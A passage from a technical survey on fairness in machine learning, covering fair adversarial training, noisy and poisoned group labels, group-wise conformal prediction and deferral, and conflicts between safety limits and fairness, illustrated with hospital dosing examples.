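Xu and colleagues proposed Fair Robust Learning (FRL), which limits how far each class's standard and robust errors may exceed the average. Training gives more weight to classes that break these limits. Distance-aware fair adversarial training (DAFA), proposed by Lee and colleagues, instead shifts weight between similar classes. In its basic form, if the model gives cat images an average probability of 20 per cent of being dogs, DAFA raises the weight of cats by 0.2 and lowers that of dogs by 0.2. If the probability for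 trucks is 1 per cent, almost no weight moves between cats and trucks. The weights scale both the loss and the size of the adversarial changes made to training images.

Lee and colleagues compared DAFA on CIFAR-10 with FRL and three other repairs. CFA adjusts the strength of the training attack for each class, BAT tries to balance robustness across classes, and WAT aims directly at the worst class. All five build on TRADES, a standard form of adversarial training. Accuracy under attack, in per cent, was:

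| Method | Average class | Worst class |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES alone | 49.8 | 21.3 |
| FRL | 44.7 | 25.8 |
| CFA | 50.8 | 27.6 |
| BAT | 45.9 | 17.8 |
| WAT | 46.3 | 28.6 |
| DAFA | 49.1 | 30.5 |

DAFA improved the worst class by 9.2 points and reduced the average by less than 1 point. If the same class was worst before and after, the other nine lost nearly 2 points each on average. CFA is a reasonable alternative, as it raised the average slightly and improved the worst class by 6.3 points. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, DAFA raised the worst class's accuracy only from 1.3 to 2.3 per cent, so the attack still succeeded on almost every image in that class.

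Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, list several newer repairs, including one that applies DRO to image classes and one that penalises patterns of confusion between classes. Their own contribution is a way to check models after training. For each image, they calculate

√(π/2) × max(0, score of the right class − highest score of any other class)

This is a lower bound on how much an attacker must change the image to alter the prediction. Averaging it within each class gives a certified score per class without running any attacks. Cats had the lowest score in 13 of 17 CIFAR-10 models, and dogs in the other four. Two of five models for ImageNet, a much larger image collection, had at least one class with a score of 0.000.

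Shah and colleagues conclude that more robust models tend to be less fair, because the gap between their best and worst classes is larger. Their table also supports the opposite conclusion, because the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality relative to the average, tends to be lower in the more robust models. One of the least robust models had the smallest gap, 0.11, and its worst class scored 0.047. The model with the highest average had a gap of 0.32, but its worst class scored 0.335, more than twice the score of the other model's best class. The second model is therefore the better choice for someone who needs protection in the worst class.

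The order in which certified scores rank models can change with temperature, a setting that controls how confident a model's outputs look. When Shah and colleagues tuned it, one model's average score rose from 0.222 to 0.324 and another's fell from 0.483 to 0.309, which reversed their order.

### Image classes are not social groups

Disparities between image classes, such as cats and cars, don't show that adversarial training harms minorities. A class is an answer that the model has to give, whereas a social group consists of people for whom any of the answers may be correct. An image classifier has to tell cats from dogs, but a model that diagnoses infections doesn't have to tell city residents from villagers.

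Robust training could make a model less fair if one group's cases lie closer to the decision threshold. If a measurement error of 1 unit changes the recommended dose for 5 of 100 patients in group A but for 20 of 100 in group B, group B is less protected even if both groups have the same error rate on exact readings. Robust training may then move the threshold in a way that harms group B more. An auditor should measure both standard and robust error by group, since neither can be inferred from the other.

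*To be Robust and to be Fair* (2023) combined adversarial training with three kinds of fairness method, then attacked the models using face photographs of young and older people. For every combination and on both fairness measures, unfairness was at most 0.07 at the lowest attack setting and at least 0.44 at the highest. Adding fairness methods to adversarial training therefore did not make the models' fairness robust. The result doesn't show whether adversarial training alone would have made them more or less fair.

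### When the group labels are wrong

A fairness constraint can only protect the groups in the records, which may be out of date or based on a guess from a postcode. Suppose a tenth of the patients in each group appear in the records as members of the other. The hospital's software satisfies demographic parity for the recorded groups, as follows:

| Patients who get the strong dose | Recorded as A | Recorded as B | True rate |
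|---|---|---|---|
| Truly in A | 40 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 50% |
| Truly in B | 0 of 10 | 30 of 90 | 30% |
| Recorded rate | 40% | 40% | |

The recorded gap is zero, but the true gap is 20 points. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) proves that if the recorded groups have the right sizes and a share γ of a group's members have the wrong label, the group's true rate can miss its target by at most γ. Here, each group's true rate differs from the overall rate of 40 per cent by exactly 10 points, the most this bound allows.

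Random errors are less harmful. Suppose the true rates are 50 and 30 per cent, and a random tenth of the people recorded in each group belong to the other. The recorded rates are then 48 and 32 per cent, a gap of 16 points instead of 20, so a hospital that wants a true gap of at most 5 points has to keep the recorded gap to at most 4. Wang and colleagues note that a stricter limit on the recorded gap can be enough with two groups, but that more groups, or a model that uses the recorded group as an input, may require other methods.

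They propose two:

- **DRO for each group.** The constraint must hold for every distribution within a distance γ of the recorded group's distribution. This requires only an estimate of γ.
- **Soft group assignments.** The hospital asks a small sample of patients for their true group and estimates how likely each recorded label is to be right. The constraint must then hold for every assignment of group probabilities to patients that fits these estimates.

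The first method can be extremely cautious. Suppose each group's rate may be at most 5 points below the overall rate, and γ is 10 per cent. To be safe, each group's recorded rate would have to be 5 points above the overall rate, but the groups cannot all be above it at once. The only remaining options are to give the strong dose to everyone or to at most 5 per cent of patients. The second method is less cautious because it uses more information about the errors. Its guarantee depends on a sample that represents the current population, and Wang and colleagues leave the effect of a mismatch to future work.

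They tested both methods on income predictions for 48,842 people in the US census, grouped by race into three groups, and on credit card defaults of 30,000 people in Taiwan, grouped by three levels of education. They randomly gave between 10 and 50 per cent of people a wrong group label. Ordinary constraints continued to hold for the recorded groups, but the violations for the true groups grew as the labels became less accurate. On average, both robust methods satisfied the constraints for the true groups at every noise level.

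Both robust methods made more prediction errors than the ordinary constraint, and the difference grew with the noise. DRO generally had the higher error rate. With correct labels, requiring fairness raised the error rate only from 14.47 to 14.59 per cent for income and did not raise it for credit. The loss of accuracy therefore came mostly from not knowing who belonged to which group, which makes it worthwhile to improve the labels.

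### When someone plants false records

Poisoning is the deliberate insertion of false training data. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, consider an attacker who can replace a random share α of the records with anything at all. They prove that such an attacker can sometimes force any learning method to return an unfair model. The extra gap is of the order of

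α / (share of the rarer group)

This applies to demographic parity. For equal opportunity, the relevant share is of all people who are in the rarer group and should get the favourable decision.

A small example explains why the method can't prevent this. A hospital has 1,000 records, 50 of them from group B. An attacker replaces ten records, nearly all of them from group A, with invented patients in group B. The hospital now sees 60 patients in group B and has to choose between two dosing rules that are equally accurate. Each rule gives the strong dose to 60 per cent of group A and to 30 of the 60 patients in group B, as follows:

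| Recorded patients in group B | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Strong | Standard |
| 10 | Standard | Strong |
| 20 | Strong | Strong |
| 20 | Standard | Standard |

If the invented patients are those in the second row, rule 1 gives the strong dose to 30 of the 50 real patients, or 60 per cent, and is fair. Rule 2 gives it to 20 of 50, or 40 per cent. If the invented patients are those in the first row, the results are reversed. The records are identical in both cases, so either rule the hospital chooses may leave a gap of 20 points, which equals 0.01/0.05. If group B made up half of all patients, the same attack could create a gap of only 2 points.

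More data doesn't help, because the hospital would face the same choice with a million records in the same proportions. The hospital can't rely on accuracy to detect the attack either. Konstantinov and Lampert show that the attacker can sometimes make every method return a model with the best possible accuracy and a large fairness gap.

They also analyse two learning methods whose gap is within a constant factor of this minimum when there is enough data. These methods limit the damage but can't remove it, so Konstantinov and Lampert stress strict data collection. They cite earlier experiments in which poisoning severely damaged fair models. One defence worked in tests, but it had been tried only against attacks on accuracy, so it is unclear whether it would protect fairness.

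In the example, checking records is most useful in group B. Sixty records chosen at random would contain fewer than one invented patient on average, but checking all 60 records from group B would expose all ten, if the hospital can verify that each patient exists.

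## Does reporting uncertainty treat groups equally?

A system can state its uncertainty correctly on average and still be badly wrong about a minority. Suppose the hospital's software predicts a range for each patient's length of stay, and its coverage, the share of ranges that contain the true length, is 90 per cent. If group A makes up nine tenths of the patients and group B the rest, and coverage in group A is 94 per cent, then coverage in group B is only 54 per cent, because 0.9 × 94 + 0.1 × 54 = 90. A doctor who trusts the stated 90 per cent will be misled about nearly half the patients in group B.

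Giving large groups the same coverage is fairly easy, but making the ranges equally useful to them is harder. One set of experiments suggests that equal coverage can even make people's decisions less equal.

### Calibrating each group separately

Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *With Malice Towards None*, proposed **equalized coverage**, which requires, for every group g,

P(the range contains the outcome | group g) ≥ 1 − α

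To achieve this, the hospital runs split conformal prediction separately for each group, so the interval width for group B depends only on group B's calibration patients. Both groups can share the same underlying model.

Romano and colleagues tested this on survey data from 15,656 Americans, predicting how much each person used medical services. With a target of 90 per cent, the results were:

| Calibration | Group | Coverage | Average width |
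|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | Non-white | 92.0% | 2.907 |
| Everyone together | White | 87.1% | 2.907 |
| Each group separately | Non-white | 90.4% | 2.738 |
| Each group separately | White | 90.2% | 3.150 |

The widths are on a logarithmic scale, so a width of 3.150 means that the top of the range is about 23 times the bottom, compared with 15 times for a width of 2.738. Part of the original gap came from giving everyone a range of the same width. With a model that predicts a wider range for less predictable people, coverage was 90.5 and 89.4 per cent even without separate calibration.

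Romano and colleagues argue that decision-makers should know when one group's ranges are wider, even though the difference could itself be considered unfair, because knowing may prompt them to collect more data or measure better features for that group.

The ranges are less reliable for small groups. If group B has only ten calibration patients, the 90 per cent range has to be as wide as the largest of their ten errors, so one unusual patient determines the range for the whole group. Coverage also depends more on who is in the calibration set. With ten patients, one set in ten would give group B an actual coverage below 79 per cent. With 1,000 patients, one set in ten would give coverage below about 89 per cent.

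### Finding the groups that need help

The problem gets worse when groups are defined by several characteristics at once. *Conformal Classification with Equalized Coverage for Adaptively Selected Groups* (Zhou and Sesia, 2024) simulates patients with six possible diagnoses. The patients are divided by two colours, five age groups and four regions, which makes 40 combinations. Blue patients are a tenth of the total and harder to diagnose. With 1,000 calibration patients, each combination that includes blue has only about five. A 90 per cent guarantee for each combination needs at least nine, so for many of these patients the software would have to list all six diagnoses.

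Zhou and Sesia therefore protect only the group that seems to need it most. Their method, AFCP, works as follows:

1. For each calibration patient, compute a prediction set from the other patients' data and record whether it misses the true diagnosis.
2. For each characteristic, find the group with the highest miss rate.
3. If the highest of these rates is significantly above the target, select that characteristic.
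4. Give the new patient every diagnosis in the ordinary prediction set, plus every diagnosis in a set calibrated on people who share the patient's value of the selected characteristic.

The first three steps include the new patient among the calibration patients, once with each possible diagnosis. Otherwise, using the same data to choose a group and to calibrate could undermine the guarantee. Step 4 can only add diagnoses, so AFCP never reduces coverage for a group that is already well covered.

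In the simulation, ordinary sets covered blue patients too rarely, and calibrating all 40 combinations produced sets too large to be informative. AFCP reached the target coverage for blue patients with sets only slightly larger on average than the ordinary ones, although it sometimes fell a little short when data were scarce.

AFCP can still miss a group whose low coverage does not show up in any single characteristic. Suppose coverage is 98 per cent for white men and black women but 82 per cent for white women and black men, and the four groups are equally large. Coverage is then exactly 90 per cent for each race and each sex. *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses such cases with FAREG, which trains a neural network to find a group with the lowest possible coverage, subject to a minimum size. Without the minimum,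 a large enough search would always find a few people whom the sets happened to miss. FAREG then draws several groups from the network's output, calibrates a set on each, and combines these sets with the ordinary one.

On simulated data in which red women and blue men were harder to diagnose, FAREG was the only method that kept coverage for this group above 90 per cent at every sample size. A version of AFCP that could select two characteristics also exceeded 90 per cent with 500 or more cases, but its prediction sets were considerably larger. As printed, FAREG's formula gives the enlarged set to every patient, including those outside the learned groups, so everyone's predictions lose some precision. A learned group is also harder to explain to a doctor than "patients over 70".

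### Equal coverage for people with the same outcome

Two groups can have equal coverage overall but unequal coverage among people with the same outcome. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression*, found this in income predictions that satisfied equalized coverage. Among the tenth of people with the lowest incomes, the predicted ranges contained the true incomes of about 65 per cent of men but 55 per cent of women.

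They therefore proposed **equal opportunity of coverage**, which requires

P(the range contains y | group g, outcome y) to be the same for every group g

and also requires the target coverage for the population as a whole. It often conflicts with equalized coverage. Suppose the hospital's ranges cover 95 per cent of short stays and 70 per cent of long stays in both groups, which satisfies the new criterion. If 80 per cent of stays are short in group A but only 40 per cent in group B, overall coverage is 90 per cent in group A and 80 per cent in group B.

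Wang and colleagues state a theorem that the two criteria can't both hold if outcomes differ between the groups and coverage depends on the outcome. This is true when there are only two possible outcomes, but not in general. Suppose coverage is 100 per cent for short stays, 90 for medium stays and 80 for long ones. If group A has equal numbers of all three and group B has equal numbers of short and long stays but no medium ones, both groups have 90 per cent coverage overall and both criteria hold. This is unlikely in real data, so a hospital will usually have to choose between the two criteria.

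The BFQR method sorts calibration cases into bins by outcome and calibrates each group separately within each bin. A new patient's outcome is unknown, so BFQR tries every bin. For each one, it adjusts the predicted range with that bin's margin and keeps the part that lies inside the bin. It then joins these parts.

On the income data, the average coverage gap between men and women with similar incomes was 5.0 percentage points with equalized coverage and 3.1 with BFQR. Overall coverage was 90.0 per cent for both sexes with equalized coverage, but 91.0 for men and 89.6 for women with BFQR. On medical data, BFQR reduced the gap between racial groups from 6.5 to 4.0 points and made the ranges 28 per cent narrower, but its overall coverage was 92.7 per cent for white people and 88.5 for the others.

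BFQR chooses each bin's coverage to make the ranges as narrow as possible, and only the average over all bins has to be 90 per cent. People with unusual outcomes may therefore get equally poor coverage in both groups. Equalized coverage is also easier for doctors to use, because they know a patient's group but not how long the patient will stay. Equal opportunity of coverage makes most sense when one outcome matters more than others, as low income does in decisions about benefits.

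### Overlapping groups in changing data

All these methods assume that calibration data are typical of new cases. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) avoids this assumption by adjusting its ranges after each hit or miss, but it controls only the overall miss rate. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea with an algorithm called MVP, which controls the miss rate within each group, even when groups overlap and an adversary chooses the data.

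MVP assigns each possible outcome a score between 0 and 1 that measures its disagreement with the model's prediction, and includes every outcome whose score is at most a threshold q. It divides the possible thresholds into buckets. For each group and bucket, it records the number n of past cases and the surplus V, which is the number of covered cases minus 90 per cent of n. If 84 of 100 cases were covered, V is −6. For a new patient, MVP computes for each bucket

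balance = Σ [ exp(ηV / f(n)) − exp(−ηV / f(n)) ] / f(n)

where the sum runs over all groups the patient belongs to, η is a step size, and f(n) grows slightly faster than √n. For a woman over 70, the sum has one term for women and one for older patients. A negative balance means that thresholds in this bucket have covered too few people like her. MVP then chooses q:

- If every balance is positive, it uses the lowest threshold, 0.
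- If every balance is negative, it uses the highest, 1.
- Otherwise, it finds two neighbouring buckets whose balances have opposite signs and picks a threshold on one side or the other of the border between them, at random.

If the balances are −3 and 1, MVP picks the first bucket with probability 1/4 and the second with probability 3/4, so that the weighted balances cancel. The two thresholds are so close together that they almost always either both cover the patient or both miss. So whether or not the patient is covered, the result worsens one bucket's record about as much, on average, as it improves the other's. An adversary cannot exploit this as long as it can't concentrate the scores in the tiny gap between the thresholds, and adding a little random noise to the scores prevents it from doing so.

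Because the guarantee applies to each bucket as well as each group, MVP can't reach its target by alternating between infinite and empty ranges. For a group with n cases in a given bucket, the gap between actual and target coverage shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so a group with a quarter as many cases has about twice the gap. This rate is almost the best possible, since even perfect ranges would show random variation of about this size. But the constant in the bound is so large that, with 20 groups and 10 buckets, the bound is uninformative until a group has more than half a million cases in one bucket. Bastani and colleagues believe the gap grows more slowly with the number of groups and buckets than their proof implies.

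Their experiments were much more encouraging. They predicted stock volatility over 20 years, with groups made up of every trading day, every second day, and so on up to every twentieth day, and disturbed the returns differently in each group. MVP reached the target coverage in every group, but ACI did not. They also calibrated on California census data and tested on Pennsylvania data. There, MVP had the correct coverage and gave narrower ranges than split conformal prediction.

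MVP can produce unnecessarily wide ranges when this protection isn't needed. In Wang and colleagues' tests, where the data did not drift and the groups did not overlap, its ranges were about 5 per cent wider than separately calibrated ones on the income data and 28 per cent wider on the medical data.

Ramalingam and colleagues show that their link between swap regret and coverage also holds within groups. Under the same smoothness condition, low swap regret within groups is equivalent to the kind of guarantee MVP gives. Low ordinary regret within each group isn't enough, even if all cases come from one fixed distribution.

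They also analysed a simpler algorithm that generalises ACI. It keeps one number θ for each group and sets a patient's threshold to the sum of the θs for the patient's groups. With a 90 per cent target and step size η, a miss raises each of these θs by 0.9η and a hit lowers them by 0.1η. As with ACI, adding up the updates gives a bound, here for each group:

misses in the group − 10 per cent of its cases = (change in the group's θ) / η

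so coverage in the group is close to the target whenever its θ hasn't moved far. Ramalingam and colleagues prove that the total error in a group grows at most as √T over T cases. Ignoring constants, √T is 100 after 10,000 cases. For a group with 5,000 members, this is an error of 2 percentage points, but for a group with 100 members the bound says nothing. In their experiments, θ stayed much smaller than the proof allows, and the algorithm reached the target coverage faster than MVP. Unlike MVP, it doesn't guarantee correct coverage at each threshold.

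### Do people make fairer decisions with equal coverage?

A prediction set is useful only if it helps someone decide. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested this on 600 paid participants in three tasks:

- **Photographs.** Participants saw a picture of a person for one second and chose one of 20 occupations. The groups were younger, middle-aged and older people, and people of unknown age.
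- **Biographies.** They read a short biography and chose one of ten occupations. The groups were women and men.
- **Voices.** They listened to an actor and chose one of eight emotions. The groups were again women and men.

The groups are made up of the people being judged, not the participants. For each task, the researchers divided 200 participants evenly between four conditions. One condition offered no help, and the other three offered prediction sets with a coverage of about 90 per cent and told participants the expected coverage. "Marginal" sets used one conformal calibration for everyone, "equalized" sets used a separate calibration for each group, and "average-size" sets used a probability cut-off chosen to give a certain average number of labels. Each participant answered 50 questions after 20 practice rounds, which gave 30,000 responses in total. The researchers had registered their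 hypotheses and analysis in advance.

They measured the benefit to each group as an odds ratio, the odds of a correct answer with help divided by the odds without it. For someone who would be right 60 per cent of the time without help, an odds ratio of 1.37 means an accuracy of 67 per cent, and 0.91 means 58 per cent. The estimates take account of differences in difficulty between questions. They were:

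| Task | Group | Average-size | Marginal | Equalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Younger | 1.19 | 1.34 | 1.37 |
| Photographs | Middle-aged | 1.12 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Photographs | Older | 1.17 | 1.08 | 0.91 |
| Photographs | Unknown age | 1.07 | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| Biographies | Women | 1.91 | 1.46 | 1.91 |
| Biographies | Men | 1.42 | 1.63 | 1.44 |
| Voices | Women | 1.32 | 1.34 | 1.43 |
| Voices | Men | 1.30 | 1.36 | 1.12 |

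Prediction sets usually helped, but not equally. To compare the methods, Cresswell and colleagues divided the odds ratio of the group that benefited most by that of the group that benefited least. A value of 1 means that all groups benefited equally:

| Task | Sets | Coverage gap (points) | Gap in set size (labels) | Ratio of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Average-size | 5.8 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
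| Photographs | Marginal | 11.4 | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| Photographs | Equalized | 2.6 | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| Biographies | Average-size | 3.3 | 0.01 | 1.34 |
| Biographies | Marginal | 2.7 | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| Biographies | Equalized | 0.0 | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| Voices | Average-size | 2.8 | 0.12 | 1.02 |
| Voices | Marginal | 3.9 | 0.07 | 1.01 |
| Voices | Equalized | 0.6 | 0.71 | 1.28 |

In all three tasks, equalized sets had a smaller coverage gap than marginal sets but a less equal effect on accuracy across groups. The researchers attribute this to set size. A group that is harder for the model needs more labels per set to reach 90 per cent coverage than an easier one. A set of two labels helps a person much more than a set of five, so the easier group benefits more. Across the experiments, differences in benefit followed differences in set size and in how often a set contained a single label, but showed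 no clear relation to differences in coverage. Cresswell and colleagues therefore recommend equalizing set size or the frequency of single-label sets.

There is fairly good, though not conclusive, evidence that equal coverage can make outcomes less equal. The ratio of benefits compares the two most extreme groups, so random variation pushes it above 1 even for a fair method, especially with four groups. The researchers report it as a descriptive figure. If separate calibration made no difference, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that all three tasks would show a difference in the observed direction. The apparent harm to older people and people of unknown age was not statistically significant.

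The case for equalizing set size is weaker, because no condition was designed to do this. For biographies, the average-size sets differed by only 0.01 labels between women and men, but the benefits were as unequal as with equalized sets. For photographs, the average-size sets differed more in size than the marginal sets but had a more equal effect. Equal set size could also mislead. If two-label sets contain the correct label in 97 per cent of cases in an easy group and 75 per cent in a hard one, a doctor who knows only the average coverage will trust the hard group's sets too much.

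Participants also had to answer every question, so they had to guess even when shown a set of six occupations. A doctor who sees six possible diagnoses can order another test, so large sets may be more useful in a hospital than they were in these experiments, provided that someone acts on the uncertainty they indicate.

### Which patients does the system defer?

One way to act on the warning is to let the software decide only when it is confident and defer all other cases to a doctor. This can reduce the gap in errors between groups if the software's uncertainty estimates are reliable, but it can widen the gap if the software is overconfident about one group.

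Suppose the software would make 12 errors per 100 patients in group A and 24 in group B:

| | Deferred | Errors among deferred | Errors among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20 | 8 | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| Group B, reliable uncertainty | 50 | 21 | 3 of 50 (6%) |
| Group B, overconfident | 20 | 4 | 20 of 80 (25%) |

With reliable uncertainty, the gap in error rates among the patients whom the software still handles shrinks from 12 points to 1. With overconfidence, it grows to 20 points, although the software defers the same share of each group. Group B's error rate even rises slightly, because the deferred patients were easier than average for their group. In general, if a group has an error rate e and the software defers a share s of its cases, with an error rate of e_s among them, the error rate changes by

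−s (e_s − e) / (1 − s)

Deferral therefore helps a group only if the software is less accurate on that group's deferred cases than on its cases overall. If the group that was already better off gains more, the gap between groups widens. Equal deferral rates are not evidence of fairness, but a hospital can check whether deferral helps each group by comparing the software's recommendations for deferred patients with what the doctors later find.

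Separate calibration would help in the overconfident case because it enlarges group B's prediction sets, which sends more of the group's patients to a doctor. But it only ensures that the sets are right on average within the group, so the software may still defer the wrong patients.

A drawback of reliable deferral is that half of group B now waits for a doctor, compared with a fifth of group A. If doctors make errors in 10 per cent of the deferred cases, total errors fall to 6 per 100 in group A and 8 in group B, and that reduction is probably worth the wait. If the doctors are no more accurate than the software, group B waits longer for no benefit.

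### When more data would help

Whether group B has to keep waiting depends on why the software is uncertain about it. The software has more epistemic uncertainty about groups with few records, but aleatoric uncertainty can also be higher for one group, and collecting more records won't reduce it.

A linear model of length of stay makes the difference concrete. With k normally distributed features centred on zero and n patients, the expected squared error for a new patient is

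σ² (1 + k / (n − k − 1))

The first part, σ², is aleatoric. The second part is epistemic and disappears as n grows. Suppose σ is 3 days in both groups, and the hospital fits a separate model with 20 features to each. With 4,021 patients in group A, the typical error is 3.0 days. With 41 patients in group B, it is 4.2 days, and another 380 patients would reduce it to 3.1. But if σ is 5 days in group B, the error can't fall below 5 days without new features.

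In practice σ is unknown, but the hospital can train the model on half of group B's records and then on all of them. If the error is clearly lower with all the records, collecting more will probably help. In both of Zhou and Sesia's main tests, the disadvantaged group was harder to predict partly because the researchers had made its outcomes more random. More data would make calibration for such a group more precise, but its prediction sets would remain large.

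Drift brings back epistemic uncertainty, which lasts longer in small groups. Suppose a mutation makes old records useless, and the hospital then treats 90 patients a week from group A and 10 from group B. After five weeks, the typical error is 3.1 days in group A but 3.9 in group B. Group B takes 42 weeks to reach the 421 patients needed to bring its error down to 3.1 days. If a new mutation arrives every year, group B has less reliable predictions most of the time.

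The hospital can shorten this period by choosing whose outcomes to record, a strategy called active learning. Suppose it can follow up only 20 patients a week. If it picks them at random, after ten weeks it will have about 180 records from group A and only 20 from group B, which is too few to fit group B's model. If it picks ten from each group every week, it will have 100 records from each, and the typical error will be 3.4 days in both. Group A's error would have been only slightly lower, at 3.2 days, with random selection. The difference between random and balanced selection would be smaller if the groups shared a model.

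Wang and colleagues suggest using equal opportunity of coverage to guide this choice, so that differences in coverage don't distort comparisons of uncertainty. The width of a range still doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of uncertainty. A hospital that always follows up the patients with the widest ranges could spend its whole budget on a group whose outcomes are just more random.

Active selection can also spoil the calibration. The hospital can calibrate each group using the records of patients picked at random from that group. But if it picks the patients whose predictions are most uncertain, they are not typical of their group, and the hospital needs a separate random sample to check whether its stated 90 per cent is true.

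## When do safety limits and fairness requirements conflict?

Safety limits and fairness requirements conflict when the most that one group can safely receive of something valuable is less than what another group can. The system can then make the groups more equal only by giving the better-served group less or by exposing the other group to more harm than the limit allows. Drift can create this conflict in a system that used to satisfy both requirements, either because the harm changes or because the system no longer has enough current data to establish that one group is safe.

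### Two groups under one limit

As an illustration, suppose the hospital's software offers a new drug to a share x of the patients in each group. The drug causes a serious reaction in 4 per cent of the patients who receive it, in group A and group B alike. The hospital allows at most 3 expected reactions per 100 members of a group, whether or not they receive the drug, so

0.04x ≤ 0.03

and it can treat 75 per cent of each group. So far, the safety limit and fairness are compatible.

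A mutation then raises the reaction rate in group B to 10 per cent. The safety limit now caps group B's share at 0.03/0.10, or 30 per cent. If the hospital also has a gap limit, under which the two shares may differ by at most 10 percentage points, it can treat no more than 40 per cent of group A. With 1,000 patients in each group, the figures are:

| | Treated in A | Treated in B | Reactions in A | Reactions in B |
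|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the mutation | 750 | 750 | 30 | 30 |
| After it, safety limit only | 750 | 300 | 30 | 30 |
| After it, safety and gap limits | 400 | 300 | 16 | 30 |

The gap limit prevents 14 reactions in group A, but 350 patients in that group lose access to a drug that the hospital considered safe enough for them, and nobody in group B benefits.

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016) describes a fairness ratio as a kind of safety factor, like the margin between a structure's design load and the load that would break it. If the share of group B treated had to be at least the usual 80 per cent of the share of group A treated, the hospital could treat at most 37.5 per cent of group A.

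The result also depends on whose harm the safety limit covers. Suppose the hospital limits only the average reaction rate across both groups, which allows 60 reactions among the 2,000 patients. To treat as many people as possible, it would give the drug to everyone in group A and to 200 patients in group B, who would have 20 reactions. With the gap limit, it would treat 500 patients in group A and 400 in group B. The gap limit doubles the number of patients treated in group B, but it also doubles their reactions to 40, more than a separate limit for the group would allow.

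### When no policy meets every requirement

Treating nobody satisfies both the safety limit and the gap limit, so these two alone can never rule out every policy. Adding a minimum level of service can make the requirements impossible to meet together. If the hospital must treat at least 50 per cent of each group, no policy meets all three requirements after the mutation, because the safety limit allows it to treat at most 30 per cent of group B.

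The contradiction is harder to notice if the minimum applies to all patients together. Suppose the hospital must treat at least half of its 2,000 patients. It can satisfy any two of its requirements:

| Share of A | Share of B | Safety limit | Gap limit | Half of all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 30% | Met | Broken | Met |
| 40% | 30% | Met | Met | Broken |
| 50% | 50% | Broken | Met | Met |

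No policy meets all three requirements, because the safety and gap limits together allow the hospital to treat at most 35 per cent of its patients. An engineer who checks the requirements in pairs would miss this. The problem starts when the reaction rate in group B reaches about 6.7 per cent, well below 10 per cent. At that point the feasibility margin is zero, so Slater's condition fails.

Some decision processes allow no fair policy, even without a safety limit. Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019) prove this in *Fairness with Dynamics* for demographic parity over a whole sequence of decisions, when fairness applies to people's outcomes and those outcomes depend on their condition. For example, if 80 per cent of group A and 50 per cent of group B recover whatever a hospital does, no policy can equalise recovery rates. If fairness applies only to who gets a drug, a fair policy always exists, because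 the hospital can give everyone the same chance of getting it regardless of their condition.

### Equal risk but unequal data

A conflict can also arise when both groups face the same risk. Suppose the reaction rate is 4 per cent in each group, but the hospital has to estimate it from n past patients. To be cautious, it uses a 95 per cent one-sided upper bound:

0.04 + 1.645 √(0.04 × 0.96 / n)

It then divides 0.03 by this bound to find the largest share it may treat. If drift forces it to discard three quarters of its records, the caps change as follows:

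| | Records for A | Records for B | Cap for A | Cap for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All records | 10,000 | 400 | 69% | 53% |
| Recent records only | 2,500 | 100 | 65% | 42% |

Keeping risk equal across the groups leads to unequal service, and discarding old data widens the difference from 16 to 23 points. The formula is a normal approximation, which is crude for small samples. With 4 reactions in 100 records, an exact calculation would give group B a cap of only about 34 per cent.

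A permitted gap of 10 points would now limit group A to 63 per cent with all the records and 52 per cent with only the recent ones. The hospital could not meet a minimum of 50 per cent for each group after discarding its old records, even though the drug is equally safe for both groups. Equalized coverage would not help, because it makes the bounds for both groups equally reliable but not equally tight.

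*European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016) demonstrates "uncertainty bias" with simulated loans. Everyone had a 95 per cent chance of repaying, regardless of race. When non-white people made up less than 30 per cent of the population, the algorithm refused them loans because its estimate of their chance of repaying was too uncertain. As their share approached 50 per cent, everyone received an offer. The 30 per cent threshold presumably depends on the sample size and on how cautious the lender is, so it could be very different for other lenders.

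A low cap also slows the collection of the records needed to raise it, because the hospital learns about reactions only from the patients it treats. To raise group B's cap from 42 to 50 per cent, the hospital needs about 260 recent records instead of 100. If 50 patients from group B arrive each week, the hospital can treat only 21 of them in the first week, and reaching 260 records takes about seven weeks. If another mutation comes sooner, group B's cap may never reach 50 per cent.

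### Fairness as a limit on exploration

In a changing environment, a system has to keep retrying options whose past results may be out of date. A safety limit restricts it to options it has reason to consider safe, and fairness requirements can restrict it in other ways.

Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, study a strict fairness rule based on merit. A learner may choose action a with a higher probability than action a′ only if a really has the higher long-term reward. Formally, with high probability and at every step,

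if Q\*(s, a) ≥ Q\*(s, a′), then P(a | s) ≥ P(a′ | s)

where Q\*(s, a) is the expected discounted reward of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. An action might be hiring from one group of applicants. The rule applies even while the learner is ignorant, so until it has good evidence that one action is better, it must choose all of them equally often.

Jabbari and colleagues prove that learning under this rule can take exponentially long. Their proof uses a chain of n states with two actions, "right", which leads to the next state, and "left", which leads back to the start. Every state has a reward of 0.5 except the last, whose reward is either 0.5 or 1. If the last reward is also 0.5, both actions are equally good everywhere, so the learner has to choose them with equal probability. It can't rule this out until it has seen the last state, so until then it has to choose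 this way at every step, and a single "left" sends it back to the start. With 20 states, it needs 19 "rights" in a row, which takes about a million steps on average. A learner without the fairness rule could go right 19 times. With k actions, of which only one leads forward, the number of steps grows as kⁿ.

Letting the learner choose a worse action slightly more often than a better one helps little. If the probabilities may differ by up to α in the wrong direction, the lower bound grows as (k/(1 + kα))ⁿ. With 20 states, two actions and an α of 0.1, this expression is still about 27,000.

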